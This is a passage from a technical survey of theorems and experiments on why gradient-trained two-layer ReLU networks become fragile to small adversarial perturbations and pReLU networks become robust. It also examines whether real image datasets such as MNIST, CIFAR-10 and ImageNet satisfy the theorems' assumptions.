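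An example from a positive cluster and one from a negative cluster with the same noise vector $\xi$ are $\sqrt2$ apart, so an attacker can move either of them to the midpoint $(\mu_q+\mu_l)/2+\xi$ with a perturbation of length $\sqrt2/2$. Whatever label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two examples.

We can count the vulnerable clusters by arranging the midpoints in a table with a row for each positive cluster and a column for each negative cluster. If every row contains a midpoint that the classifier does not label positive, all the positive clusters are vulnerable. Otherwise some row is entirely positive, so every column contains a positive midpoint and all the negative clusters are vulnerable. At least $\min(k_+,k_-)$ of the $k$ clusters are therefore vulnerable for each value of the noise. With balanced classes, an attack of this size succeeds at least half the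 time. If only one of 100 clusters is negative, the theorem guarantees a success rate of only 1%.

The limit is nearly attainable. The most accurate classifier for these data, known as the Bayes classifier, is the sign of

$$\sum_{y^{(q)}=1}e^{d\,\mu_q\cdot x/\sigma^2}-\sum_{y^{(q)}=-1}e^{d\,\mu_q\cdot x/\sigma^2}.$$

The largest exponential dominates, so this classifier nearly always chooses the label of the closest cluster mean. It withstands perturbations of size up to $(\sqrt2-\nu)/2$ with probability at least $1-2k\,e^{-d\nu^2/(64\sigma^2)}$, unless $\nu$ is extremely small. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, $\sigma=1$ and $\nu=0.3$, it withstands perturbations of size up to about 0.56 on more than 99.9% of new examples. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these data.

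### The convergence theorem

The theorem considers gradient flow on the squared loss $\frac12\sum_i(y_i-N_\theta(x_i))^2$, with exactly $m$ training examples from each cluster. It requires, up to logarithmic factors and constants:

- a power $p>2$;
- noise $\sigma\le\sigma_0$ for a sufficiently small $\sigma_0$, and a dimension $d$ of at least $\sigma_0^{-2}$;
- between $\sigma_0^{-2}$ and $e^{\sigma_0^{-2}}$ examples per cluster;
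- starting weights of size $\sigma_0^{8k}$, with $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$ for every neuron;
- for every cluster, at least one neuron of the right sign that starts closer in angle to that cluster's mean than to any other mean of its class. No neuron may start near the boundary between two such regions, or near the boundary of the region in which it would be inactive on all the means of its class.

*Then with high probability over the training set, there are times $t^*$, of order $\log(1/\sigma_0)$, and $T^*$, at least of order $\sigma_0^{-\min(p-2,2)}$, such that throughout the interval from $t^*$ to $T^*$ the network differs from $F^{(p)}$ by at most order $\sigma_0^2$ everywhere on the unit sphere. During this interval it withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt2/2-\tilde O(\sigma_0^{2/p})$ on nearly all new examples.*

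The only condition on the width is that each cluster has a neuron of its own, so $k$ neurons can be enough. The starting weights, however, must be extremely small. With ten clusters, $\sigma_0=0.1$ and all hidden constants set to 1, they would have to start at $10^{-80}$.

**Choosing a cluster.** As in ReLU networks with tiny starting weights, the neurons turn before they grow. A positive neuron turns to increase the sum of $y^{(q)}\max(0,a_q)^p$, where $a_q$ is its cosine with the mean of cluster $q$. Let $a_1$ be its largest cosine with a positive mean and $a_2$ the second largest, or zero if that is negative. Without noise, this gives, up to a constant factor in the speed,

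$$\frac{da_1}{dt}\ge p\,a_1(1-a_1^2)\big(a_1^{p-2}-a_2^{p-2}\big).$$

For $p>2$ the right side is positive whenever $a_1>a_2$, so the neuron turns toward the mean that was closest at the start. For $p=2$ the right side is zero, and the neuron need not turn toward any one of the positive means. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* had already proved a local version of this for training on the means themselves. In that setting, a positive neuron near the average of its class moves closer to that average if $p=1$ and away from it if $p\ge3$.

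Under the conditions on $d$ and the number of examples, noise adds error terms of order $\sigma^2$ to the inequality. By a time of order $\log(1/\sigma)$, each neuron's cosine similarity with its chosen mean has reached $1-\tilde O(\sigma^2)$.

**Growing.** Let $z_q$ be the sum of $\|w_j\|^2$ over the neurons that chose cluster $q$. Because $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$, the output on this cluster is about $\pm z_q$, and the remaining error is $1-z_q$. In suitable units of time,

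$$\frac{dz_q}{dt}=(1-z_q)\,z_q+\tilde O(\sigma^2)\,z_q.$$

This is logistic growth, so each $z_q$ rises exponentially from its tiny starting value and then levels off near 1, its value in $F^{(p)}$. Neurons that are inactive on all the means of their class stay small.

Once aligned, the neurons could still drift away from their means as the network grows. Min and Vidal show that the cosines fall at a rate of at most order $\sigma^{\min(p,4)}$. A drop of order $\sigma^2$ in the cosines therefore takes time of at least order $\sigma^{2-\min(p,4)}$, which gives the lower bound on $T^*$. Raising $p$ from 3 to 4 lengthens this guaranteed period from order $1/\sigma$ to order $1/\sigma^2$, but raising it above 4 has no further effect.

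**From closeness to robustness.** If the trained network, suitably rescaled, differs from $F^{(p)}$ by at most $\nu$ on the unit sphere, then it is robust to perturbations of size up to $(\sqrt2-8\nu^{1/p})/2$ on nearly all new examples. The proposition is stated for functions whose output is proportional to the length of the input, whereas a pReLU network's output grows with the $p$-th power of that length. This difference should not matter, because rescaling the input leaves the predicted label unchanged in both cases.

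However, for $p=3$ the bound guarantees half of the best possible radius only if $\nu$ is below about 0.0007. If the hidden constant in the theorem were 1, $\sigma$ would have to be below about 0.026. The experiments below succeed with much more noise.

### Why random starting weights are excluded

In high dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every cluster mean, so no random neuron is clearly closer to one mean than to the others. With 1,000 dimensions and five positive clusters, a typical random neuron's two largest cosines with the positive means are about 0.037 and 0.016. For $p=3$, the inequality above then gives a speed of only about 0.002. If $\sigma=0.1$, an error of order $\sigma^2=0.01$ can outweigh it, and the particular training examples may determine which cluster the neuron ends up with.

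Min and Vidal describe this as a "burn-in" phase. They expect their theorem to describe training once the neurons have left the boundaries, but they have no proof that the neurons always leave. The assumption matters because setting suitable weights in advance requires knowing the cluster means, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

The experiments testing this gap used ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, 5,000 examples, $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=3$. Gradient descent from random weights of scale $10^{-7}$ converged to $F^{(3)}$ within 600 steps. It also did so when the neurons were first shifted slightly, each toward a randomly chosen cluster mean. Neurons without this shift took longer to align.

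The other restrictions seem less serious. The analysis of how neurons become matched to clusters also works for classification losses, because it uses only the gradient at an output of zero. For the exponential loss, however, the growth equation becomes $dz_q/dt=e^{-z_q}z_q$, whose solution has no closed form, and the weights never level off. The theorem also doesn't cover times after $T^*$, so it doesn't provide a pReLU counterpart to the theorems about the infinite-time limit of ReLU networks.

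### Experiments on synthetic clusters

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* tested the conjecture on six positive and four negative clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The networks had 2,000 neurons and starting weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$. Stochastic gradient descent ran for 200,000 passes through the data, in batches of 100. With $p=1$ the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the two class averages, and with $p=3$ they pointed along the ten cluster means. The trained network was close to $F$ for $p=1$ and to $F^{(3)}$ for $p=3$, and the distance from $F$ grew slightly with the noise. For ten clusters, the formulas predict a radius of 0.32 for $F$ and 0.71 for $F^{(3)}$. Under a gradient-based Euclidean attack, the $p=3$ network was much more robust.

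The 2025 paper tested whether other changes to the network would work as well. It used 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, for which the predicted radii are 0.22 and 0.71. A ReLU network with 200 neurons was not robust, and neither was a four-layer ReLU network, a network with tanh activation (a smooth S-shaped curve), or a linear classifier. The pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to the best possible robustness.

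Min and Vidal then removed the division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$. This does not change which functions the network can represent, because the output weights can absorb the missing factor, but training no longer found a robust classifier. The margin problem may explain why. Without the division, a neuron's output grows with the power $p+1$ of its parameters, so a large output needs a comparatively small norm. On noise-free data, fitting $m$ clusters then takes a squared norm proportional to $m$ with separate neurons, but only to $m^{p/(p+1)}$ with one averaging neuron. For $m=12$ and $p=3$ the ratio is 12 to 6.4, so averaging again needs the smaller norm. This may not fully explain the result, since the networks were trained only until they fitted the data.

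The starting weights also had to be small. When Min and Vidal raised the standard deviation of these weights from 0.01 to 0.5, even the pReLU network was fragile. They relate this to Melamed and colleagues' result that the parts of the starting weights that training never changes create adversarial directions.

### Experiments on images

For real data, *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* labeled handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even, so each digit is a natural cluster within its class. Once the mean image is subtracted, two pictures of the same digit tend to have a large positive correlation, and pictures of different digits a small or negative one. The networks had 500 neurons and were trained with Adam for 50 passes over the data on the cross-entropy loss, the standard classification loss, from ordinary starting weights that were not small.

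Robustness increased with $p$ under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and accuracy on unchanged images was slightly higher than with the ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory's explanation does not apply directly. The stable rank of the hidden layer's outputs also rose substantially with $p$, meaning that the network used more distinct patterns, and the paper conjectures that this explains the gain. The pReLU networks were also more robust on the usual ten-digit task, where the labels already separate the clusters, so the activation may help in ways unrelated to hidden clusters.

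Another experiment used Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. A ResNet152, a deep image network pretrained on the ImageNet collection, turned the photographs into feature vectors. The experiment merged the 256 classes into ten groups without regard to meaning and trained a pReLU network with 2,000 neurons to predict the group. The feature vectors formed clusters, so this setting is closer to the theorem's than raw images are. The paper plots the robustness of the parity and Caltech256 networks over a range of attack strengths.

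In both experiments, the inputs were first centred and scaled to norm 1. The scaling matters because with $p=3$, doubling an input's length makes the output eight times as large. A pReLU layer inside a deep network would need some way to keep its inputs at similar lengths.

### Do real features form Gaussian clusters?

The convergence theorem assumes that the means are perpendicular and equal in length, and that the noise is short compared with the means. The fragility theorem for ReLU networks allows $\sigma$ up to 1 and small correlations between means, so the contrast between the two activations is proved only for data with little noise. Raw images do not meet these conditions, but the features inside a pretrained network might.

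In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on such features. They used quadratic discriminant analysis, an old statistical method that fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose Gaussian fits it best. Because the classifier has an explicit formula, they can compute a radius within which its prediction cannot change. If the Gaussians have orthonormal means and the same round shape, this radius at a class mean is exactly $\sqrt2/2$, the optimum found by Min and Vidal.

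That radius applies to features, so they divide it by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant to get a radius for images. The encoder is the network that produces the features, and the constant is the largest factor by which it stretches small changes near the image. They also bound how much certified accuracy is lost when the features are only roughly Gaussian. If the true feature distribution has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the fitted mixture, certified accuracy falls by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower it by up to 10 percentage points, and at a divergence of 2 the bound guarantees no accuracy at all. The features here have 128 dimensions. If the errors in separate dimensions added up, staying below 0.02 would allow each only about 0.00016.

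The method classified 90.1% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table compares its certified accuracy with the best earlier result that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list for each Euclidean attack size.

| Attack size | Gaussian features | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet it certified 45.7% of images at size 1.0 and 31.1% at size 2.0. DensePure, the best method in the paper's comparison, reached 67.0% and 42.2%, but took about 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7. The paper only estimates the Lipschitz constant by sampling, so its certificates are not guaranteed. If the estimate is too low for an image, the radius given for that image is too large.

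These results support the Gaussian assumption only weakly. Every class in both datasets passed a statistical test of normality, but the features had been trained to fit the assumption. Emmanouilidis and colleagues started from an encoder that others had fine-tuned against adversarial attacks. They trained new layers on top of it with an objective that pushes different classes toward perpendicular directions and spreads each class equally in all directions. For ImageNet, they added a term that directly penalizes departures from a Gaussian. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce features close to the theorem's data, but not that pretrained features already have this form.

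The training also used the label of every class, and each class became one Gaussian. ReLU networks become non-robust when one label covers many clusters and training doesn't use the cluster labels. *Feature Averaging* already proves that an ordinary ReLU network becomes robust when trained on cluster labels, which were available here, so no new activation is needed.

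## Which datasets satisfy the assumptions?

The table compares the conditions that each theorem so far places on the data, for inputs or cluster means of norm $\sqrt d$. As before, $\Delta=4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d$ measures the effect of the noise, and $\sigma_0$ is the largest noise level allowed in the pReLU theorem. "Order" means up to constant and logarithmic factors.

| Theorem | Points or means | Noise | Training examples | Clusters | Smaller class | Conclusion |
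|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal points, ReLU | Inner products at most $\kappa$ | None | $n\le\frac{d+1}{3(\kappa+1)}$ | Each point counts as one | Share $c$; the bound grows like $1/c$ | Every KKT point is fragile on the training set |
| Nearly orthogonal points, leaky ReLU | Inner products at most $\kappa$; norms may differ | None | $3n\kappa\le\gamma^3d$ | Each point counts as one | No condition | One possible limit, with a flat boundary |
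| Clusters, ReLU | Inner products at most $\kappa$ | $0<\sigma\le1$ | At least $k\ln^2d$, at most a power of $d$ | $k\le\frac{d-\Delta+1}{10(\kappa+\Delta+1)}$ | Share $c$, with $c^2k$ growing | Every KKT point is accurate and fragile on new examples |
| Feature averaging, ReLU | Exactly orthogonal | $\sigma=1$ | At least order $k^7$ | At most order $d^{1/10}$ | Constant share | Neurons average the means, so the network is fragile |
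| pReLU, $p>2$ | Exactly orthogonal | $\sigma\le\sigma_0$, with $\sigma_0$ small and at least order $1/\sqrt d$ | Equal numbers per cluster, at least order $\sigma_0^{-2}$ | No separate limit | No condition | Neurons learn single means, so the network is robust |

### What the conditions allow in 10,000 dimensions

Setting $d=10{,}000$ in these inequalities gives the limits below, with $\gamma=\frac12$ for the leaky ReLU and hidden constants of 1 for feature averaging.

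| Data | Largest number of points or clusters |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal points, ReLU | 3,333 |
| Random points, ReLU | about 12 |
| Orthogonal points, leaky ReLU | 10,000 |
| Random points, leaky ReLU | about 3 |
| Clusters with orthogonal means, $\sigma=0.01$ | 26 |
| Clusters with random means, $\sigma=0.01$ | about 4 |
| Clusters with orthogonal means, $\sigma=0.1$ | 2 |
| Clusters with orthogonal means, $\sigma=1$ | none |
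| Feature averaging | 2 |

The theorem limits how large the inner product of any two points in the dataset can be in absolute value. For random points on the sphere of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions, these inner products have a standard deviation of 100. With 12 points, the limit is about 277, and all 66 inner products stay below it roughly 69% of the time. With 15 points, the limit drops to 221, and all 105 stay below it only about 6% of the time. For a thousand random points to satisfy the assumption, the dimension would have to be about 210 million.

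For clusters at $\sigma=1$, $\Delta$ is 3,684 and the upper bound on the number of clusters $k$ is 0.17, so even one cluster violates the assumption. Two clusters with orthogonal means require $21\Delta\le d-19$, which gives the earlier figure of 1.4 million dimensions. A hundred clusters need about 8.4 billion dimensions. Averaging over a hundred orthogonal means reduces robustness by only a factor of 7.

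### Which conditions could be relaxed?

Much of this strictness comes from the proofs, whose constants 3 and 10 allow for the worst case, where every other point interferes with the wrong sign. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) uses a less conservative measure and proves that gradient flow on the squared loss fits weakly correlated data with a network whose width is only of order $\log n$. The condition limits the largest factor by which the matrix of inner products, with its diagonal set to zero, can stretch a vector. For labels $\pm1$ and inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, that factor must stay below $d/\sqrt n$. For random points it is about $n+2\sqrt{nd}$, so 10,000 dimensions allow about 48 points instead of 12.

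That is still of order $\sqrt d$, and Dana and colleagues leave order $d$ as an open problem. Their theorem is also about fitting the data, not robustness. Their method can handle $2d$ points consisting of an orthogonal basis and its negatives, but the theorem of Vardi and colleagues excludes any dataset containing both $x$ and $-x$. Work on the training path is more restricted. In 2026, Town and colleagues assumed exact orthogonality and named weakly interacting and clustered data as next steps.

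The limit $\sigma\le1$ is assumed partly for convenience. Frei and colleagues say that their accuracy theorem extends to $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors, when there are few clusters and their means are weakly correlated.

Equal norms matter little for fragility. Take orthogonal points with norms $R_i$ and the network with one averaging neuron per class, without biases. Its robust radius is

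$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^nR_i^{-2}\Big)^{-1/2},$$

which equals $\sqrt{d/n}$ when all the norms are $\sqrt d$. Halving the norms of half the points multiplies the radius by 0.63, so unequal norms do not rescue the network.

It is less clear how much class balance is needed. Both labels must occur, or there is no boundary to cross. But on orthogonal points the averaging network has radius $\sqrt{d/n}$ even if only one example is negative, so the factor $1/c in the theorem is loose there. Without biases, a network with one neuron per example is also a KKT point. If only one example is negative, a positive input in that network has to move halfway toward it to cross the boundary, a distance of $\sqrt{d/2}$. The claim that every KKT point is fragile at every training point therefore requires some balance when the network has no biases.

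### Which conditions are essential?

The theorems cannot do without many nearly orthogonal directions within a class. Suppose that each class has $k/2$ clusters, that any two means of the same class have cosine $a\ge0$, and that means of different classes are orthogonal. The averaging network without biases then has the robust radius

$$\sqrt{d\Big(\frac a2+\frac{1-a}k\Big)}$$

at a cluster mean. For $a=0$ this is the familiar $\sqrt{d/k}$. For any fixed positive $a$, the radius no longer shrinks to a negligible fraction of $\sqrt d$ as clusters are added. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, it is 10 for $a=0$, 18.6 for $a=0.05$ and 32.9 for $a=0.2$, while the best possible radius is 70.7. A modest shared direction within each class removes much of the fragility, even though the neurons still average.

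A theorem in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) supports the same conclusion for a different kind of data. The data are orthogonally separable, meaning that examples of the same class have positive inner products and examples of different classes have negative ones. For two classes and suitable small starting weights, the exact limit of gradient flow is a network that behaves as if it had one neuron per class, each pointing in the direction that maximizes the smallest inner product with the examples of its class.

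They do not study robustness, but their formula implies a lower bound on the robust radius. If any two examples of the same class have a cosine of at least $\nu$, that smallest inner product is at least $\sqrt\nu$ times the smallest input norm. The output weights are scaled so that both classes reach the same margin, and a neuron's input on the opposite class is never positive. The robust radius at every training point is therefore at least $\sqrt\nu/2$ times the smallest norm. For $\nu=0.25$ this is a quarter of the smallest norm, regardless of the number of examples. So gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network can produce a robust classifier on data with this geometry.

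Clean labels are essential for clusters but not for nearly orthogonal points. The theorem on nearly orthogonal points holds for any labels, including random ones, because no two points are close together. In a cluster with $\sigma=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, two examples are about 1.4 apart. If one of them has the wrong label, no classifier that fits both can have a robust radius above 0.7 at both, so the comparison with a robust network that fits the training set no longer works. Noisy labels also make accuracy harder to prove. Frei and colleagues noted in 2023 that every useful accuracy bound for nonlinear networks that fit noisy labels required fewer examples than dimensions.

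### Why a linear classifier can separate the clusters

The limit on the number of clusters has a side effect: it makes the classification problem linear. Let $u=\sum_qy^{(q)}\mu_q$ again, and let $x=\mu_r+\xi$ be a new example from a positive cluster. Then

$$u\cdot x=d+\sum_{q\ne r}y^{(q)}\mu_q\cdot\mu_r+\sum_qy^{(q)}\mu_q\cdot\xi.$$

The first sum is at least $-k\kappa$. With high probability, each term of the second is at most $\sigma\sqrt d\ln d=\Delta/4$ in absolute value. Hence

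$$u\cdot x\ge d-k\Big(\kappa+\frac\Delta4\Big)\ge0.9\,d,$$

because the assumption keeps $k(\kappa+\Delta+1)$ below $d/10$. For a negative cluster the signs are reversed. Frei and colleagues prove that the sign of $u\cdot x$ is the correct label with probability at least $1-2d^{1-\ln(d)/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions the chance of an error is below $10^{-14}$, so a single linear classifier almost certainly separates even a training set of a million examples.

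A linear classifier is already accurate on these data, so a network needs its hidden layer only for robustness. A network that imitates the linear classifier has no training errors to push it toward a more complicated boundary. Many datasets lack this property. In the earlier example with clusters at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, no linear classifier works, and the assumption fails because $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have inner product $-d$. The assumption also excludes two clusters in the same direction at different distances from the origin. In such cases a network needs a nonlinear boundary just to fit the training set, and the theorems don't establish whether that boundary would also be robust.

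Frei and colleagues leave open whether KKT points of ReLU networks predict at least as well as the maximum-margin linear classifier when the data are linearly separable but not clustered. Until that is settled, even the part of their result about accuracy depends on the data being clustered.

### Centred data never qualify

Centring, which means subtracting the average input from every example, is a standard step before training. It always breaks the assumptions. If the inputs add up to zero and have norm $\sqrt d$, then for any example

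$$\sum_{l\ne i}x_i\cdot x_l=-d,$$

so at least one inner product has absolute value $d/(n-1)$ or more. Therefore $n\kappa$ exceeds $d$, but the ReLU theorem for nearly orthogonal points requires it to be below about $d/3$, and the leaky version requires even less. The same calculation with equally likely clusters gives $k\kappa>d$, where the clustered theorem allows at most $d/10$. Exactly orthogonal means cannot add up to zero at all, which excludes the feature-averaging and pReLU theorems too.

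This is probably a limitation of the proofs more than a property of centred data. If we subtract the mean from orthogonal points in two classes of equal size, the worst-case bound on $y_ix_i\cdot u$ becomes useless, but the quantity itself still equals $d$, because the small negative inner products with the two classes nearly cancel. A proof that used the signs of the labels might cover this case.

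### How images compare

Uncentred images fail the assumptions for a different reason. Min and colleagues' 2023 paper on early alignment points out that MNIST pixels are never negative, so any two raw images have a nonnegative inner product whatever their labels. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) uses MNIST as a "prototype for highly correlated data" and notes that the correlation is even stronger within a class.

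A small sample from a centred dataset could still be nearly orthogonal if the inner products between its images are small enough. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of MNIST's 784 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them) account for 90% of the variance. The root-mean-square inner product between two random centred images is therefore at least $0.9/\sqrt{86}\approx9.7\%$ of the average squared norm. It would be 3.6% if the variance were spread evenly over all 784 dimensions. If $\kappa$ is 9.7% of $d$, the theorem on nearly orthogonal points allows three images.

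*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) likewise found a sample of 1,000 centred MNIST images to be highly ill-conditioned, with far more variation in some directions than in others. The generalization to other noise that Frei and colleagues describe instead requires that the noise not be large in any single direction.

CIFAR-10 has too many images for its dimension to satisfy the assumptions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls training on its 50,000 images with 3,072 dimensions "not high-dimensional", and Frei and colleagues say the same of the dataset in their leaky ReLU paper. The ReLU theorem for nearly orthogonal points allows at most 1,024 points in 3,072 dimensions, even if they are exactly orthogonal. Fifty thousand random points would need about 860 billion dimensions to satisfy the theorem.

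The clustered theorem has no such limit on examples, but it requires tight clusters. Ten clusters with orthogonal means in 3,072 dimensions satisfy the assumption only if $\sigma\le0.0165$. At $\sigma=0.0165$, two images from different clusters would be about 60 times as far apart as two from the same cluster. At $\sigma=1$, they would still be $\sqrt2$ times as far apart.

*Few-Shot Image Classification Along Sparse Graphs* (2021) measured distances within and between classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It compared raw pixels with the 512 features that a pretrained ResNet18 computes. In Imagenette, a small subset, the features of two images from the same class were 23.25 apart on average. If each class were one cluster of the model with $\sigma\le1$ and orthogonal means, images from different classes would have to be at least 32.9 apart. The paper describes a lack of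 clustering, based on the small difference between the two kinds of distance, although the features showed more structure than the pixels.

### Do natural classes contain orthogonal subclasses?

The theorems can explain fragile image classifiers only if a class such as "dog" consists of many groups of images whose means are nearly perpendicular. The experiments with merged image classes in *Feature Averaging* and *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* do not test this, because people had already labeled the subclasses as separate classes.

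Features learned with labels for the subclasses are not good evidence either. Deep networks often show neural collapse, in which the last-layer features of each class gather around a single point late in training and the class means spread as far apart as possible. Min and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data. All features of a class end up on one line, and the lines of different classes are perpendicular because ReLU features cannot be negative. Training can therefore create perpendicular clusters, one for each label, so perpendicular class means in a network trained on ten labels do not show that the images had this structure beforehand. Training also removes most of the variation within a label, which is where any unlabeled subclasses would be.

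Handwritten digits are the closest match to the assumptions. The correlations between centred images make classifying digits as odd or even loosely resemble a problem with ten clusters. But having only ten clusters accounts for little fragility. For perpendicular means of norm $\sqrt{784}=28$, the averaging network has a robust radius of about 8.9, while the best possible radius is 19.8.

Examples within a class may also vary continuously instead of falling into groups. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) models each class as a low-dimensional subspace, an assumption that also fits Melamed and colleagues' measurements. Under this assumption, a network can also be fragile because training does not change the parts of its weights perpendicular to the data.

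### What the models are good for

Artificial data make it easier to isolate the effect of the training method. When an image classifier fails under attack, the cause could be noisy labels, overlapping classes, too few examples, a network that is too small, or the training method. In the clustered model, the labels are correct, the clusters are far apart, the number of examples and the width can be large, and an explicit network of the same kind is robust. If gradient flow still converges to a non-robust network, the training method is responsible. One such example, even an artificial one, is enough to refute the general claim that well-separated classes, plenty of data and a wide network guarantee robustness.

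The mechanism is sensitive to correlations within a class. In the calculation with the cosine $a$, correlations of 0.2 more than triple the averaging network's radius at 100 clusters. Applying the theorems to photographs would require finding the subclasses, measuring the inner products of their means, and checking whether a perturbation along $u$ is nearly as effective as the best attack. Averaging plausibly contributes to adversarial examples in images, but without these measurements its share of the effect is unknown.

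The case for applying the theorems to text is even weaker. An attacker changes a text by replacing characters or words, and a small Euclidean change to a word's numerical representation usually does not produce the representation of another word. The theorems could at most describe attacks that change the representations directly, and only if the representations formed the kind of clusters the theorems assume.

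## Do the theorems describe networks trained for a finite time?

The fragility theorems for ReLU networks describe the limit of gradient flow as time goes to infinity, and they apply only if the loss falls below $1/n$ at some point. Actual training stops after a finite number of steps and may never fit the data.

### Does training reach a small loss?

In their theorem on clusters, Frei and colleagues assume a small loss, so they don't need to analyse the path of training. For nearly orthogonal points, Kou and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches a small loss in networks with no biases and fixed output weights. If $d$ is at least a large constant times $n\kappa$, the width is at least of order $\log n$, and the step size and starting weights are small enough, the logistic loss falls like $1/t$ and the weights grow like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

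This does not quite complete the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, which concerns networks with biases and two trained layers. Kou and colleagues show that their leaky ReLU networks approach a KKT point, but only if the direction of the weights converges, and they do not show it for their ReLU networks. Schechtman and Schreuder's result for stochastic gradient descent gives KKT directions only if the normalized margin stays away from zero. If the margin tends to zero, the limit points satisfy only a weaker condition.

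### Two neurons and two training points

Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a case small enough to follow step by step. The inputs are the numbers $-1$ and $+1$, each labelled with its own sign, and the network is

$$N(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2).$$

Training adjusts $w_1,b_1,w_2,b_2$ to lower the exponential loss $L=\frac12e^{N(-1)}+\frac12e^{-N(1)}$. If $L$ is below $\frac12$, the network classifies both points correctly.

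Gradient flow can converge to only one direction here, with $(w_1,b_1,w_2,b_2)$ proportional to $(1,1,-1,1)$. This direction has the best possible robust radius, which is 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this by checking all 121 combinations of activation patterns, 11 for each neuron. How quickly does gradient descent approach this direction?

**Specialization.** Once $L$ is below $\frac12$, the first neuron is active at $+1$ and the second at $-1$. Suppose the first neuron is also active at $-1$, where its input is $b_1-w_1$. The negative example lowers this input by $\eta e^{N(-1)}$ in each step of size $\eta$. The positive example raises $w_1$ and $b_1$ equally, so it doesn't change $b_1-w_1$. After finitely many steps the input becomes negative, and the neuron stays inactive at $-1$ from then on. In the same way, the second neuron becomes permanently inactive at $+1$. Sometimes this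 leaves an interval in the middle where neither neuron is active, but the interval closes after finitely many steps.

**Update rules.** From then on, each neuron learns from a single example:

$$w_1\leftarrow w_1+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)},\qquad b_1\leftarrow b_1+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)},$$

$$w_2\leftarrow w_2-\tfrac\eta2e^{-(b_2-w_2)},\qquad b_2\leftarrow b_2+\tfrac\eta2e^{-(b_2-w_2)}.$$

The margins of the two examples are $m_+=w_1+b_1$ and $m_-=b_2-w_2$. Each step adds $\eta e^{-m}$ to a margin of size $m$, so a larger margin grows more slowly. For small steps,

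$$m_+(t)\approx\ln\big(e^{m_+(0)}+\eta t\big),$$

and the same holds for $m_-$. Both margins grow like $\ln t$, and the difference between them tends to zero.

**The decision threshold.** Where both neurons are active, the output is zero at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

and the robust radius is $1-|x^*|$. Because the updates change $w_1$ and $b_1$ equally, $s_1=w_1-b_1$ stays fixed, and so does $s_2=w_2+b_2$. Written in these quantities, the threshold is

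$$x^*=\frac{(s_1+s_2)+(m_--m_+)}{(s_1-s_2)+(m_++m_-)}.$$

The numerator tends to the constant $s_1+s_2$, while the denominator grows like $2\ln t$. The initial imbalance $s_1+s_2$ remains throughout training and becomes small only relative to the growing weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that, for any fixed step size up to 0.5 and almost every start with $L<\frac12$, the gap between the robust radius and its optimum is exactly of order $1/\ln t$. The exceptions are starts with zero imbalance.

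Once the neurons have specialized, gradient flow follows the same equations in continuous time and is just as slow, so the discrete steps don't cause the slowness.

### What the rate means in practice

With $w_1=2.8$, $w_2=-0.2$, zero biases and a step size of 0.05, the neurons are specialized from the start and the threshold starts at 0. But the negative example has the smaller margin, so $b_2$ rises faster than $b_1$ and the threshold moves toward the positive example. The formulas above give the following values.

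| Steps | Threshold $x^*$ | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 540 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 20 million | 0.085 | 0.92 |
| 20 trillion | 0.045 | 0.96 |

Halving the remaining error requires doubling the denominator, which means roughly squaring the number of steps. The error at 20 million steps halves by about 90 trillion steps, and halves again by about $2\times10^{27}$.

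Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove a bound with explicit constants. If the biases start at zero, $w_1$ starts between 2.7 and 3, $w_2$ starts between $-0.5$ and 0, and the step size is at most 0.3, then

$$x^*(t)\ge\frac1{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge7/\eta.$$

At 20,000 steps in the example, this guarantees only that the error is at least 0.015, a tenth of its actual value. They conclude that a standard random initialisation leads to slow convergence with constant probability. For these ranges of weights, that probability is only about 1 in 650, whereas the asymptotic theorem covers almost every initialisation.

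The experiments ran gradient descent 10,000 times with a step size of 0.05, zero biases and normally distributed weights of variance 2. Only 2,368 runs reached a small loss. The others started with at least one weight of the wrong sign and never fitted even two points, so the small-loss assumption can fail in most runs for very narrow networks.

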